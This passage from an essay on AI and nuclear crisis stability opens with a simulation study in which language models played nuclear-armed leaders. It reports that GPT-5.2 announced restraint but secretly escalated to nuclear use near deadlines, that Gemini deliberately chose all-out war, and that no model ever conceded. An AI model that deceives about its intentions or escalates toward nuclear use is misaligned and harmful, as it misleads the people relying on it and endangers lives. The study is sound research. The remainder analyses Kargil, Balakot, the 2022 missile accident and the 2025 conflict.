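In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a much longer simulation. Three newer models, GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games. On each turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They had 30 actions to choose from, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored each action, but the models saw only the descriptions.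 Nuclear threats and alerts began at 125, the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450 and threats of a full-scale nuclear strike at 850. All-out nuclear war scored 1,000.

Nine games had no stated deadline and twelve did. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two sets.

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Median of its highest score in each game | 175 | 900 |
| Times it reached tactical nuclear use | 1 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
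| Games won against the other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually said it would show restraint and did, and its opponents learned that they could safely pressure it. With a deadline, it could abandon that restraint near the end. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint for weak resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a full-scale nuclear strike and won. In another game, GPT-5.2 wrote in its own assessment that time pressure might be "biasing assessments toward worst-case interpretations". Six turns later, it chose an expanded nuclear campaign.

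The models went through the same steps on every turn, with or without a deadline, so they were not hurried in the way a president would be. The deadline instead made it riskier to wait, because a side that was behind on the last turn would lose for good. In the earlier model of a first strike, a leader who expects to lose anyway needs less evidence of an attack before striking. GPT-5.2 may have been responding to that kind of incentive. Its behaviour is therefore better evidence about "use it or lose it" than about having little time to think.

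Payne also did not run the same crisis with and without a deadline. The scenarios differed in other ways too, such as whether a leader feared a first strike or the fall of the regime. Payne acknowledges that this prevents a clean test, but thinks the deadlines mattered because each model behaved fairly consistently across scenarios. However, Claude's highest scores had a median of about 850 in both sets of games, so a deadline did not make every model more aggressive. GPT-5.2's medians come from only six and eight appearances.

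Random accidents made some of the worst outcomes go further than the models had chosen. To imitate the confusion of war, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one and told only that model about the change. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because of an accident. It had chosen a final nuclear warning (scored 950) in one game and the expanded nuclear campaign (scored 725) in the other. Some of Payne's footnotes describe the all-out strikes as GPT-5.2's choice, but the main results show that they were accidents. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, by the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike.

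The accidents don't explain why the models never made concessions. Eight of the 30 available actions involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one. The most conciliatory action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of all actions taken. Payne suggests that training may have made the models unable to give in, or that they may have treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The rules may also have contributed. Every game ended with a winner, so a model had little to gain from a compromise that real governments might welcome.

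Nuclear threats seldom made the models back down. After an opponent acted at the nuclear level, they reduced their own level of escalation only about a quarter of the time. The British MPs in Schwartz and Horowitz's survey, however, became more willing to give way when they faced an automated nuclear threat. A government that used these models to predict how human leaders would react to such a threat might therefore expect a fight where people would have compromised.

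Payne cites research by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. Those models, like Payne's, made the decisions themselves. An AI adviser would still have to persuade a person, and the developers of a military system would presumably train it for the task. Tao thinks further training could fairly easily change how readily a model recommends nuclear use. Companies also replace their models often, and two models from one company can behave quite differently, as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did in Tao's experiment. A military would therefore have to repeat these tests on the version it planned to install.

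### Trust learned in calm conditions

GPT-5.2's opponents judged it by its earlier restraint, which misled them in several deadline games. Officers could make the same mistake with their own AI adviser. If they get to know it through routine work and unhurried exercises, they will learn how it behaves when waiting carries little risk. In a real crisis, with missiles that may soon be lost, its advice could change just when they have the least time to notice. Years of good performance would have made them more inclined to follow it, as four good assessments did for Tao's participants.

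Seeing an adviser fail seems to reduce this kind of trust. In Tao's experiment, one bad assessment during practice brought launches back to about the level of people with no adviser. West Point's courses on AI may help explain why its cadets followed fewer wrong answers. Both findings suggest that training can help, but neither comes from serving officers in a crisis.

Tao's experiment does not show whether the participants who saw the adviser fail became better judges of its advice or only stopped listening to it. The fifth crisis tested them only with a false warning, so ignoring the adviser was the right answer. Ignoring it would have been wrong if it had correctly reported that a set of alarming indicators was harmless. The cadets' training did not clearly make them better at accepting correct advice. An officer who has learned only to doubt the machine might stop a launch in Petrov's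 position but still shoot down the airliner in the Vincennes crew's position.

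## Kargil in 1999 and Balakot in 2019

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. A year later their soldiers were fighting in the mountains near Kargil, in the disputed region of Kashmir, and in February 2019 each country sent jets to bomb territory held by the other. In both crises, officials received warnings of nuclear preparations that nobody has since confirmed. They had hours or days to deal with those warnings, far longer than they would have had if one country had fired a missile at the other.

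### Neighbours with five minutes' warning

Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2003), in *Early Warning in South Asia*, calculated that a ballistic missile could cross from one country to the other in as little as five minutes. Radars and satellites would give about the same warning, at best enough to confirm that the signal was genuine. Leaders would have no time to consult anyone, so any response before impact would have to be automatic, and false alarms could then start a nuclear war. Lewis, in *Night of Murder*, gives slightly longer flight times, with a Pakistani Shaheen missile reaching New Delhi in about seven minutes and an Indian Pralay reaching Islamabad in under six. Blair's timetable for the United States allows ten minutes for detection, assessment and briefing alone.

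The two countries also have different nuclear doctrines. Sood (2026), in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, explains that India has had a no-first-use policy since 2003, although it reserves the right to answer a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons. Pakistan, whose conventional forces are weaker, is prepared to use nuclear weapons first. Its policy of "full spectrum deterrence" covers both conventional and nuclear threats, and its weapons include the Nasr, a missile with a range of only 70 kilometres.

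In January 2002, General Khalid Kidwai, who oversaw Pakistan's arsenal, said Pakistan might use nuclear weapons if India seized much of its territory, destroyed a large part of its army or air force, strangled its economy, or destabilised it politically. An Indian government that was winning a conventional war would have to guess how close it was to one of these limits.

Neither country has kept its weapons ready for immediate launch. Yusuf and Zeb (2026), in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, call this "recessed deterrence", because each government would have to take several steps before it could credibly threaten nuclear use. These steps take time, but an enemy may detect them. Lewis thinks India could feel compelled to strike Pakistan's missiles while they are still in their garrisons, or to kill Pakistan's leaders before they can order the missiles to disperse. Many Indian specialists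 dispute that India is moving towards such a strategy. But if Pakistan's leaders feared such a strike, they would have reason to move the launchers early in a crisis.

### From the shepherds to Blair House

In early 1999, Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and occupied heights above the road that supplies India's Ladakh region. India's official inquiry, the Kargil Review Committee, believed that scouting parties crossed in late January or early February and that most of the force followed in late April. Indian helicopter crews repeatedly flew over the intruders without noticing them. The intruders wore camouflage and hid when they heard the engines, and the helicopters' vibration made it hard for the crews to see.

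The timeline draws mainly on the committee's findings and Sood's account.

| Date in 1999 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 May | Shepherds who gather information for the Indian army spot intruders |
| 7 May | Indian patrols confirm the report |
| 11 May | The army corps in the area reports eight intrusions in one sector, by 160 to 240 people |
| 19 May | The corps commander still has no clear picture of the size of the intrusion or who is involved |
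| 24 May | Indian Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee speaks by phone to Pakistani Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif, who says the intruders are militants |
| 26 May | India begins air strikes on its own side of the line. That night it intercepts a call between Pakistan's army chief, Pervez Musharraf, and his chief of general staff, which shows that the army planned the operation |
| 28 May | The prime ministers speak again. India has by now lost two jets and a helicopter |
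| 30 May | Pakistan's foreign secretary says it will not hesitate to use "any weapon in our arsenal" |
| 1 June | A Pakistani spokesman says this did not mean nuclear weapons |
| 12 June | Pakistan's foreign minister proposes a ceasefire in Delhi. India refuses to negotiate until Pakistan withdraws, and within a week sends Sharif transcripts of the intercepted calls |
| 2 July | US President Bill Clinton tells Sharif not to come to Washington unless he is ready to withdraw |
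| 3 July | Sharif flies to Washington. American officials receive reports that Pakistan is preparing its nuclear weapons |
| 4 July | Sharif meets Clinton at Blair House, the president's guest house, and agrees to withdraw |

The fighting lasted until 26 July. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) puts casualties at more than a thousand on each side, while *The nuclear confrontation in South Asia* (Ramana and Mian, 2003) reports estimates of 1,200 to 2,000 for both sides combined.

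India needed 23 days from the first sighting to obtain strong evidence that the Pakistani army was behind the intrusion. In this case, checking showed that the threat was worse than it had first looked. That could have pushed India towards a wider war, but India instead shared the transcripts in several capitals to turn other governments against Pakistan, which discredited Pakistan's claim that the intruders were independent militants.

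Earlier detection would have helped India more than faster decisions. The Pakistani scouts had about three months to establish themselves before the shepherds saw anyone. Had India found them in February, it would have faced a few scouting parties instead of hundreds of soldiers holding the heights. Optimists about automation mean this kind of gain when they argue that software could spot danger earlier.

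### The reported missile preparations

Bruce Riedel, Clinton's adviser on South Asia, was the only other person present when Clinton and Sharif discussed the nuclear reports. According to the Mail & Guardian, Riedel dated the "disturbing evidence" of Pakistani preparations to 3 July. NDTV reported on his 2015 obituary of Clinton's national security adviser, *Remembering Sandy Berger and the day he saved the world*. In it, Riedel wrote that the CIA's secret briefing on the morning of 4 July described Pakistan as preparing its weapons "for deployment and possible use", and that the intelligence was "very compelling".

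The Pakistani newspaper Dawn published long extracts from Riedel's paper about the meeting. Clinton asked Sharif whether he knew that his military was preparing nuclear-tipped missiles, and later whether he had ordered it. Sharif said he had not ordered it and was against it, but feared for his life in Pakistan.

An earlier Dawn report noted that Riedel's paper doesn't explain how the United States got this information or what the preparations involved. John Pike, a Washington defence analyst, told reporters that the Americans might have seen trucks carrying missiles away from the base at Sargodha. Sood also thinks the information may have come from satellite pictures of Sargodha and a missile test range. If the only evidence was that trucks had moved, the Americans could not tell from it whether Pakistan was preparing to fire its missiles or protecting them.

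In a prologue to *American diplomacy and the 1999 Kargil Summit at Blair House* (2009), Riedel writes that the account by Strobe Talbott, then deputy secretary of state, agrees with his own, including on the nuclear reports. This supports Riedel's memory of the intelligence but doesn't show that the intelligence was right, since both men presumably relied on the same reports, much as the American command posts all relied on NORAD's computers in November 1979.

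Musharraf denied that Pakistan had moved any nuclear weapons. Some Pakistani newspapers claimed that the Americans had invented the threat to force Sharif to withdraw, but Riedel insisted that the Americans were genuinely alarmed. Clinton did use the reports to pressure Sharif, but he could also have believed them.

There are similar reports about India. Ramana and Mian cite Raj Chengappa, an Indian journalist with good military contacts, who wrote that India put its nuclear forces on "Readiness State 3", meaning that some bombs would be ready to be attached to their aircraft or missiles at short notice. India, like Pakistan, denied having moved nuclear weapons. Ramana and Mian consider Chengappa's report the most credible of its kind, but it is one journalist's account.

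What Sharif knew is equally uncertain. The Kargil Review Committee thought he had probably known about the plan to cross the Line of Control, while Sood writes that the generals had not fully briefed Pakistan's political leaders. Neither account establishes whether he knew about the missiles. Riedel recalled that Sharif "seemed taken aback" when Clinton raised them. Sharif may not have known about them, or he may have been surprised that the Americans did.

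If Sharif did not know, calling the other side to check a warning is less reliable than it seems, because a prime minister can honestly deny preparations that the generals have ordered. In a crisis lasting minutes, the caller could not find out whether the person on the phone controlled the weapons.

### How the weeks helped

No missile was in the air, so Clinton could respond to the intelligence by asking Sharif about it. If the report was wrong, asking would do little harm. The American government also had time to arrange other pressure on Sharif. Saudi Arabia's ambassador, Prince Bandar, met him at the airport and pressed the American position on the drive into Washington. British Prime Minister Tony Blair also urged Sharif to withdraw. After 90 minutes of talks, Clinton and Sharif broke to consult their advisers, and Clinton phoned Vajpayee.

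It is hard to say how much the nuclear warning changed Sharif's mind. By July Pakistan was losing ground, China had advised a return to the earlier positions, and the US Congress was considering a resolution to suspend international loans to Pakistan. Clinton had also prepared a statement blaming Pakistan for the whole crisis. Sharif "went ashen" when he heard about the statement, according to Outlook India's *Excerpts* from an account of the talks.

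The weeks of fighting were also dangerous. Riedel feared that India would tire of uphill attacks with heavy losses and open another front on better ground. Indian politicians and retired officers were calling for this, and the president of the ruling party wanted to take all of Pakistani-held Kashmir. According to Open Magazine's *Kargil and Clinton*, American officials repeatedly warned Indian diplomats against crossing the Line of Control. Vajpayee kept the air force on India's side of the line throughout. Otherwise, the extra time might have led to a larger war instead of a settlement.

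### Balakot, day by day

On the afternoon of 14 February 2019, a suicide bomber drove a car full of explosives into an Indian paramilitary convoy in Pulwama, in Indian-held Kashmir, killing more than 40 people. Jaish-e-Mohammed, a militant group based in Pakistan, claimed responsibility within hours. A general election was less than two months away. Prime Minister Narendra Modi promised revenge, and India retaliated 12 days after the bombing.

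Early on 26 February 2019, 12 Indian Mirage 2000 jets bombed what India called a training camp near Balakot. The town is outside Kashmir, in Pakistan proper, which India had not bombed since the 1971 war. A few hours later, India announced that it had struck a "non-military" target and that the operation was over.

The Mirage 2000 is one of the aircraft India has relied on to deliver nuclear bombs, and Yusuf and Zeb note that Pakistan could have taken the raid for an attempt to destroy its own forces first. Pakistan's leaders decided to wait until daylight to find out what the bombs had hit. India claimed to have killed more than 350 militants, but according to Yusuf and Zeb, satellite images later showed little damage beyond trees.

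Pakistan responded the next morning, 27 February. According to Pakistan, its pilots locked on to military targets in Indian-held Kashmir but dropped their weapons about 500 yards away to show that they could have hit the targets. In the air battle that followed, Pakistan shot down an Indian MiG-21 and captured the pilot, Wing Commander Abhinandan Varthaman.

The rest of that day was the most dangerous part of the crisis. Pakistan received reports that India was preparing to fire missiles unless the pilot was returned. Pakistan's leaders convened the National Command Authority, the body that controls its nuclear weapons, and a military spokesman told reporters, "I hope you know what the National Command Authority means". Pakistan's foreign secretary interrupted a briefing for the American, British and French ambassadors to tell them that India had moved missiles closer to the border. Prime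 Minister Imran Khan tried to phone Modi. According to India's ambassador in Islamabad, Ajay Bisaria, India declined the call and suggested that any urgent message go through him.

Early on 28 February, President Trump said he expected "reasonably decent news". Khan then told parliament that Pakistan would return the pilot as a gesture of peace, and Abhinandan was back in India on the evening of 1 March.

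### A helicopter mistaken for an enemy

During the air battle of 27 February, an Indian air-defence unit near Srinagar shot down one of India's own Mi-17 helicopters minutes after takeoff, killing six airmen and a civilian on the ground. In October 2019 the head of the Indian Air Force, Rakesh Kumar Singh Bhadauria, acknowledged that an Indian missile had hit the helicopter and called it a big mistake.

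Pakistan's leaders were able to wait until morning before judging the Balakot raid. The Indian air-defence crew had to identify the helicopter in minutes, because enemy jets were nearby and a delay could have lost the crew its base. No other decision in either crisis came as close to the time pressure of a missile warning, and the crew got it wrong. One case can't establish how often such errors happen, but it shows that an armed force can misidentify even its own aircraft on a day when its government is also considering a missile strike.

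### Three versions of the missile threat

Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, later wrote that the 2019 crisis came close to a nuclear exchange. In the passages Sood cites, Indian officials told Pompeo that Pakistan was preparing a nuclear attack and that India was considering its own escalation. Pakistan's army chief, General Qamar Javed Bajwa, told US National Security Advisor John Bolton that India had moved first to deploy nuclear weapons. Pompeo wrote that American diplomats needed "a few hours" to convince each government that the other was not preparing for nuclear war.

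Indian accounts describe a threat to use missiles but no nuclear preparations. Modi said during the election campaign that there would have been a "night of murder" if Pakistan had not returned the pilot. Bisaria says India had nine missiles ready, while other reports say six or 12. At the time, India publicly denied deploying any. Lewis leaves open whether the threat was a bluff. Sood, a retired Indian diplomat, thinks Pompeo may have exaggerated but considers the American intervention critical. He also says the short-range version of India's Prithvi missile carried only conventional warheads by 2019.

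The Pakistani version gives nuclear weapons a smaller role. Yusuf and Zeb write that Pakistan's leaders took the missile threat seriously but did not believe India would fit the missiles with nuclear warheads. They prepared to respond with conventional strikes, and Lewis cites officials who said Khan was ready to respond "three times over". Yusuf was Pakistan's national security adviser and knows the people involved, but he also has reason to present their decisions as measured. The claim that nuclear weapons did not come up in the crisis communications is hard to reconcile with what Bajwa reportedly told Bolton.

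All three versions are compatible with a mutual false alarm, in which each government feared, or said it feared, preparations that the other was not making. Officials on both sides also had a motive to sound alarmed, because mentioning nuclear weapons brought Washington into the crisis. Software that forecast attacks from diplomatic reports would have trouble distinguishing a sincere warning from one meant to bring Washington in.

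The American reassurance worked because India had not fired. A missile would have landed in about six minutes, too soon for three hours of phone calls. Once it was in the air, Pakistan's radars could not have shown whether its warhead was nuclear or conventional. Pakistan's leaders could have relied on their belief that it was conventional, or waited for it to land.

### What changed between the two crises

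| | Kargil | Balakot |
|---|---|---|
| From discovery or bombing to first Indian air strike | 23 days | 12 days |
| From first air strike to the decision that eased the crisis | 39 days | 2 days |
| Time to check the main facts | About three weeks to show that Pakistan's army was involved | Hours of darkness before Pakistan could see the damage, and a few hours to check the nuclear fears |
| Direct channels | Calls between prime ministers and between heads of military operations, a foreign minister's visit, private envoys | Almost none, and India declined Khan's call |
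| Outside mediators | United States, with Saudi and British help | United States, with other governments working behind the scenes |
| Unconfirmed nuclear warnings | Pakistani missile preparations and an Indian alert | Each side's reports of the other's preparations |

No public evidence shows that AI affected the outcome of either crisis. In 2019, Pakistan mostly lost time for talking. Yusuf and Zeb report that its foreign minister could not reach the American secretary of state in the days before the Indian strike, and Khan could not reach Modi after it. Faster sensors would not have solved either problem. The two prime ministers did talk in 1999, but Sharif kept repeating that his army was not involved, so talking did not guarantee accurate information.

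*How Technology Is Breaking Crisis Management In Nuclear South Asia* argues that real-time tracking of Indian aircraft in 2019 sped up Pakistan's response, as part of a wider loss of time to deliberate. Tracking may well have helped Pakistan scramble its fighters. But Pakistan's leaders waited for daylight before judging the damage and did not retaliate until the following morning, so any minutes saved made little difference to the decision to retaliate.

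India has not become quicker to strike in recent crises. After militants attacked an Indian army camp at Uri in 2016, India took 10 days to send soldiers across the Line of Control. It took 12 days to strike in 2019 and 15 before the conflict of May 2025. In each case India chose when to act, and it used the time to pick targets and prepare foreign governments for the strike. After the first strike, the other side has less time to decide how to reply.

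### Are shorter crises more dangerous?

Yusuf and Zeb studied five crises from 2001 to 2025 and found no signals truly intended to show preparation for nuclear use. They also found no public evidence that Pakistan had begun the steps it would need to take before such use. They describe most of the missile tests and hints about nuclear weapons as "noise", meant to worry India and draw in the United States. Provocative nuclear signalling became rarer with each crisis.

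The longest of these crises was the ten-month standoff that followed an attack on India's parliament in December 2001. It also had the most talk of nuclear weapons, though one would expect it to be the calmest if shorter crises were more dangerous. Pakistan tested three kinds of nuclear-capable missile within four days in May 2002, and there were unconfirmed reports of missile movements. A long crisis also leaves more time for accidents. In March 2002, according to Ramana and Mian, an Indian officer flew a transport plane into Pakistani airspace for 11 minutes, and a Pakistani missile damaged it. The officer played down the incident to the head of the air force, who learned how serious it was only when the army's reports arrived.

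The total risk of a crisis depends on its length and the danger on each day. In 1999, 62 days passed between the shepherds' report and the Blair House meeting. If the chance of disaster were 0.1% each day, the total risk over that period would be about 6%. A three-day crisis would be as dangerous only if the daily chance were about 2%, or 20 times as high. Nobody knows the real figures, but a shorter crisis can be safer overall even if each day is much more dangerous.

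Yusuf and Zeb's finding is also limited because their five cases focus on Pakistan's behaviour and leave out Kargil, the crisis with the most specific report of Pakistani missile preparations. Sood includes Kargil and still judges that both countries' leaders were more restrained than outsiders believe. He describes the reported Pakistani move as a gesture that backfired because India did not respond. But neither Sood nor Yusuf and Zeb had access to the classified evidence that could show whether Riedel was right.

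A false alarm can start a war even if the other side has made no preparations. In November 2008, while militants were still attacking targets in Mumbai, a jailed al-Qaeda operative posing as India's foreign minister called Pakistani President Asif Ali Zardari and threatened an imminent attack. Pakistan's military made extra preparations for an Indian attack, and hours passed before US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice established that the call was a hoax. Neither country had made a nuclear threat, so this would be among the safer crises if they were ranked by the number of nuclear signals.

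The hoax did less harm than it might have because Pakistan had time to prepare for an attack without having to launch anything. Having time also helped at Balakot, and both countries had it in large part because they kept their nuclear weapons unready in peacetime. That may change, as Sood reports that India is developing sealed canisters for its mobile missiles so that it can deploy them faster, and has begun to put nuclear missiles on submarines. Yusuf and Zeb think the most dangerous future crisis would combine an Indian arsenal ready for use, political pressure on India's government to act, and a Pakistan that no longer trusted the United States to mediate.

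## The 2022 missile accident and the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan

Neither India nor Pakistan fired a cruise or ballistic missile at the other during the Kargil and Balakot conflicts. India accidentally fired one into Pakistan on 9 March 2022, and both countries deliberately fired them at each other in May 2025. Officers in the country under fire had minutes at most to judge what was coming.

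### The flight of 9 March 2022

The missile was very probably a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia. Pakistan's military described the flight at a briefing the next day, which Dawn reported. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022) gives the times to the second. The time of the turn is estimated from the missile's reported speed.

| Pakistan time | Event |
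|---|---|
| 18:43:43 | Pakistani radar picks up the missile 104 km inside India, near Sirsa, at 40,000 feet |
| About 18:45 | After flying 70 to 80 km south-west, the missile turns north-west towards Pakistan |
| 18:46:45 | It crosses the border |
| 18:50:29 | It lands near the town of Mian Channu, damaging property but hurting nobody |

Pakistan tracked the missile for 6 minutes and 46 seconds, including 3 minutes and 44 seconds in its own airspace. Pakistan's military said the missile flew 124 km inside Pakistan, while *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* puts the distance at 250 to 300 km. Covering that distance in 3 minutes and 44 seconds would require an average speed of at least Mach 3.8, but the same essay gives the missile's top speed as Mach 3.5. Pakistan's own figures are not quite consistent either. The briefing gave a speed of Mach 2.5 to 3,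 but flying 124 km in that time requires an average of only about Mach 1.9. The missile may have slowed as it came down, or followed a longer path.

Kadidal and Gairola (2022) of the defence publisher Janes put the length of the missile's whole flight from Sirsa at about 200 km. Pakistan's figures for the missile's times and speeds suggest a distance of up to 285 km.

India says it launched the missile near Ambala, about 175 km from Sirsa, where Pakistan first detected it. The Federation of American Scientists finds this more likely, because there is a known BrahMos base near Ambala but not near Sirsa. If so, the missile had been flying for three or four minutes before Pakistan's radar detected it. *The Missile Incident and Indian Misinformation*, from the Pakistani air force think tank CASS, maintains that the air force tracked the missile continuously from launch, which would rule out such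 a delay.

How long Pakistani officers had to think depends on when the threat became clear. The last column of the next table allows 60 to 90 seconds for identifying the missile, based on the essay's estimate.

| Count starts when the missile | Time to impact | Left after identification |
|---|---|---|
| Appears on radar | 6 min 46 s | About 5¼ to 5¾ min |
| Turns towards Pakistan | About 5 to 5½ min | About 3½ to 4½ min |
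| Crosses the border | 3 min 44 s | About 2¼ to 2¾ min |

### Why Pakistan held its fire

India could have ended the uncertainty sooner by calling Pakistan on the military hotline, but Pakistani officials said it did not. India stayed silent when Pakistan disclosed the incident on 10 March. The Caravan's *Playing with Fire* (2022) cites a US congressional staffer who said that officials at India's embassy in Washington had dismissed the Pakistani claim as a fabrication. India acknowledged the launch on 11 March and blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance, according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022).

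On 15 March, the defence minister told parliament that India had "later learnt" where the missile came down, as NDTV reported. USIP, an American institute that studies conflict, says this suggests that India may not have tracked the missile at all. Even so, Indian officers could have told Pakistan that the launch was a mistake. India later changed its explanation to human error and dismissed the officers involved. The Federation of American Scientists points out that this explanation was also convenient for India's arms exports, since the Philippines had agreed in January to buy BrahMos missiles for $375 million.

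Pakistan grounded military and civilian aircraft for nearly six hours and reportedly kept frontline bases on high alert until 14 March. Bloomberg's *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022) cites unnamed sources who said Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because an initial assessment indicated that something was wrong.

Several things pointed to an accident. The missile came alone, and Dawn reported that Pakistan had no sensitive installation where it fell. The military spokesman called it "certainly unarmed". The Caravan reported that senior Pakistani officers suspected it had veered off course during a test at the Pokhran firing range in Rajasthan.

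The two countries were also at peace. A 2024 article from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, notes that a ceasefire in Kashmir was holding, and that Pakistan's army was mainly watching the Afghan border while India's was mainly watching the Chinese border. Pakistan's air force didn't try to shoot the missile down, and officials explained that wartime rules are different. Pakistan was like the calm leader in the earlier false-alarm example. A frightened government might have taken the same radar track for an attack.

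Luck may also have mattered, as the title of South Asian Voices' *The Luck Factor Preventing Nuclear War in South Asia* suggests. Indian defence sources said that the missile followed its wartime route, but that "certain factors" kept any programmed target out of danger. The Caravan warns that most BrahMos missiles carry the coordinates of military, nuclear or political sites in Pakistan, and might hit them even in a misfire. If so, Pakistan might have had to interpret a strike on a command post instead of a damaged building.

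### What supersonic speed takes away

*Missile-Induced Systemic Compression* estimates that a BrahMos fired from northern or central India reaches Pakistan in two to five minutes, while Pakistan's subsonic cruise missiles take 10 to 15 minutes to reach India. The next table subtracts the time for detection and identification, assumed to be the same for both. The last row also subtracts two minutes, an invented figure, for sending and carrying out an order.

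| | Supersonic missile | Subsonic missile |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 2 to 5 min | 10 to 15 min |
| Detection and identification | 1 to 1½ min | 1 to 1½ min |
| Left before impact | ½ to 4 min | 8½ to 14 min |
| Left if a response must start before impact | None to 2 min | 6½ to 12 min |

The essay gives three minutes as the upper limit for a supersonic missile, but its own figures allow four. It describes anything under two minutes as too short for deliberation. Ten minutes would at least allow time for a hotline call, provided someone answered.

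The last row matters less for Pakistan's nuclear weapons, because with its warheads in storage it could hardly have fired one within either window.

### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-held Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. *Four Days in May* (2025), by the political scientist Christopher Clary for the Stimson Center, is the fullest early account of what followed.

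Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India struck nine sites that it linked to militants. It used cruise missiles, including the BrahMos, against Pakistan for the first time and avoided military targets. Pakistan said the strikes killed 40 civilians, while India claimed they killed more than 100 terrorists. Pakistan also claimed to have shot down six Indian jets. Clary finds evidence for up to four losses and does not rule out Indian friendly fire.

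That night, drones attacked 15 places, by India's count. India responded on the morning of 8 May by sending drones against Pakistani air-defence radars, including one at Lahore. Indian officials said the response matched the attack in kind and intensity. But Pakistan had denied launching the first drones, so its public saw the response as a new attack. The same exchange happened again the following night.

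On 8 May, US Vice President JD Vance called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business". The next day, American officials received what CNN called "alarming intelligence", and Vance phoned Modi. The table lists events from that call onward, in Pakistan time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 May, about 9 p.m. | Vance warns Modi of a high probability of "dramatic escalation" |
| 10 May, about 1:45 a.m. | Pakistan's military spokesman says India has fired six missiles that came down in India itself |
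| About 2:30 a.m. | India strikes Nur Khan airbase, next to the capital |
| 7:30 a.m. | Reuters reports the military saying that Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif has called a meeting of the National Command Authority |
| 8 a.m. | Washington announces that Secretary of State Marco Rubio has spoken to Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir |
| 8:45 a.m. | Pakistan's head of military operations phones India's, who doesn't pick up |
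| 10:30 a.m. | Pakistan's defence minister says no meeting of the authority is scheduled |
| 12:45 p.m. | The two heads of military operations speak briefly |
| 3 p.m. | They agree on a ceasefire |
| 4:55 p.m. | President Trump announces it |

India hit at least 11 military sites that night. Pakistan fired short-range Fatah missiles with conventional warheads, many of which appear to have missed or been intercepted by India. No evidence supports the claim about six stray Indian missiles. Clary suggests that Pakistan either wanted a pretext for its own missile attack or had misread signs of the Indian strike that came 45 minutes later. In the second case, the claim would have been a false alarm during the fighting.

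Nobody outside government knows what the American intelligence showed. Clary thinks it may have concerned preparations to fire ballistic missiles or a change in Pakistan's nuclear readiness. It can't have concerned the strike on Nur Khan or the announcement about the National Command Authority, because both came after it. CISS, a research centre in Islamabad, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Washington feared nuclear escalation because India was using BrahMos missiles.

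The announcement about the National Command Authority was the most open nuclear signal of the conflict, and it lasted three hours. Akhtar (2026), in *Stability under Pressure*, writes that the authority never met and interprets this as deliberate restraint. Clary thinks Pakistan's leaders probably wanted more time to arrange a ceasefire. In either case, they used hours rather than minutes. Four hours also passed between Pakistan's first call on the hotline and the first conversation.

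### Thirty seconds at Nur Khan

The best-known claim about decision time in the conflict comes from Rana Sanaullah, a politician and former interior minister who advises Pakistan's prime minister. In NDTV's *Had 30-45 Seconds To React*, he says the military had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the BrahMos missile heading for Nur Khan might be nuclear. No published radar log or military record supports the figure. The remark also had a political use. According to The Week, Sanaullah went on to call for an independent evaluation of Trump's role in saving the world from disaster, a role India denies he played.

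The figure is physically possible. Because the Earth curves, a radar on a 20-metre mast can't detect a missile flying 15 metres above flat ground until it is about 34 km away. At Mach 2.8, the missile covers that distance in 36 seconds. A radar aircraft would detect it sooner, and Pakistan had some. The 2022 missile flew at 40,000 feet, and Pakistan had nearly seven minutes. But nobody has published how high the missile that hit Nur Khan flew or which radar detected it.

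India's drones may have shortened Pakistan's warning time. They had been attacking radars for two days, and Clary notes that Pakistani crews may have reduced their radar transmissions to avoid attracting the drones, which would have limited what the radars could detect.

Radar can't identify a missile's warhead, so extra minutes would not have helped. Pakistan had to rely on what it believed about BrahMos, and the two countries disagree about whether the missile is nuclear-capable. Indian analysts maintain that all of India's cruise missiles are conventional, according to the Stimson Center. US Air Force intelligence also listed BrahMos as conventional in 2017, and the Federation of American Scientists found no public evidence that it can carry a nuclear warhead. The Arms Control Association's *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* reports that an unnamed Pakistani official called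 it nuclear-capable in 2022.

CISS treats BrahMos as a dual-capable missile and argues that a salvo of them could look like a nuclear first strike, putting Pakistan in a "use it or lose it" dilemma. India says the missile is not dual-capable, but that would not reassure Pakistani officers who didn't believe it. By 10 May they had better evidence that a BrahMos attack could be conventional, because India had fired BrahMos missiles with conventional warheads three days earlier.

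The strike on Nur Khan was more worrying for its location than for the missile used, because the base shares a military district with the Strategic Plans Division, which handles Pakistan's nuclear planning. But the Division's offices are over a kilometre from the base, and Clary concludes that India was "several doors away from the nuclear one". Indian media reported intercepted messages suggesting that Pakistan feared an attack on its command system next. If so, that fear arose after the strike, and Pakistan still had time to think. Pakistan also had about 170 warheads, and conventional strikes on 11 sites were very unlikely to destroy them all.

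### Drones, software and false pictures

Drones are the best-documented form of automation in the conflict. India sent Israeli-made Harpy and Harop drones, which attack radars, and probably used target drones as decoys. According to Indian press reports, Pakistan hid armed and surveillance drones among swarms of cheap ones, possibly meant to clutter Indian radar screens. Indian defences stopped most of the Pakistani drones, and satellite images show little damage.

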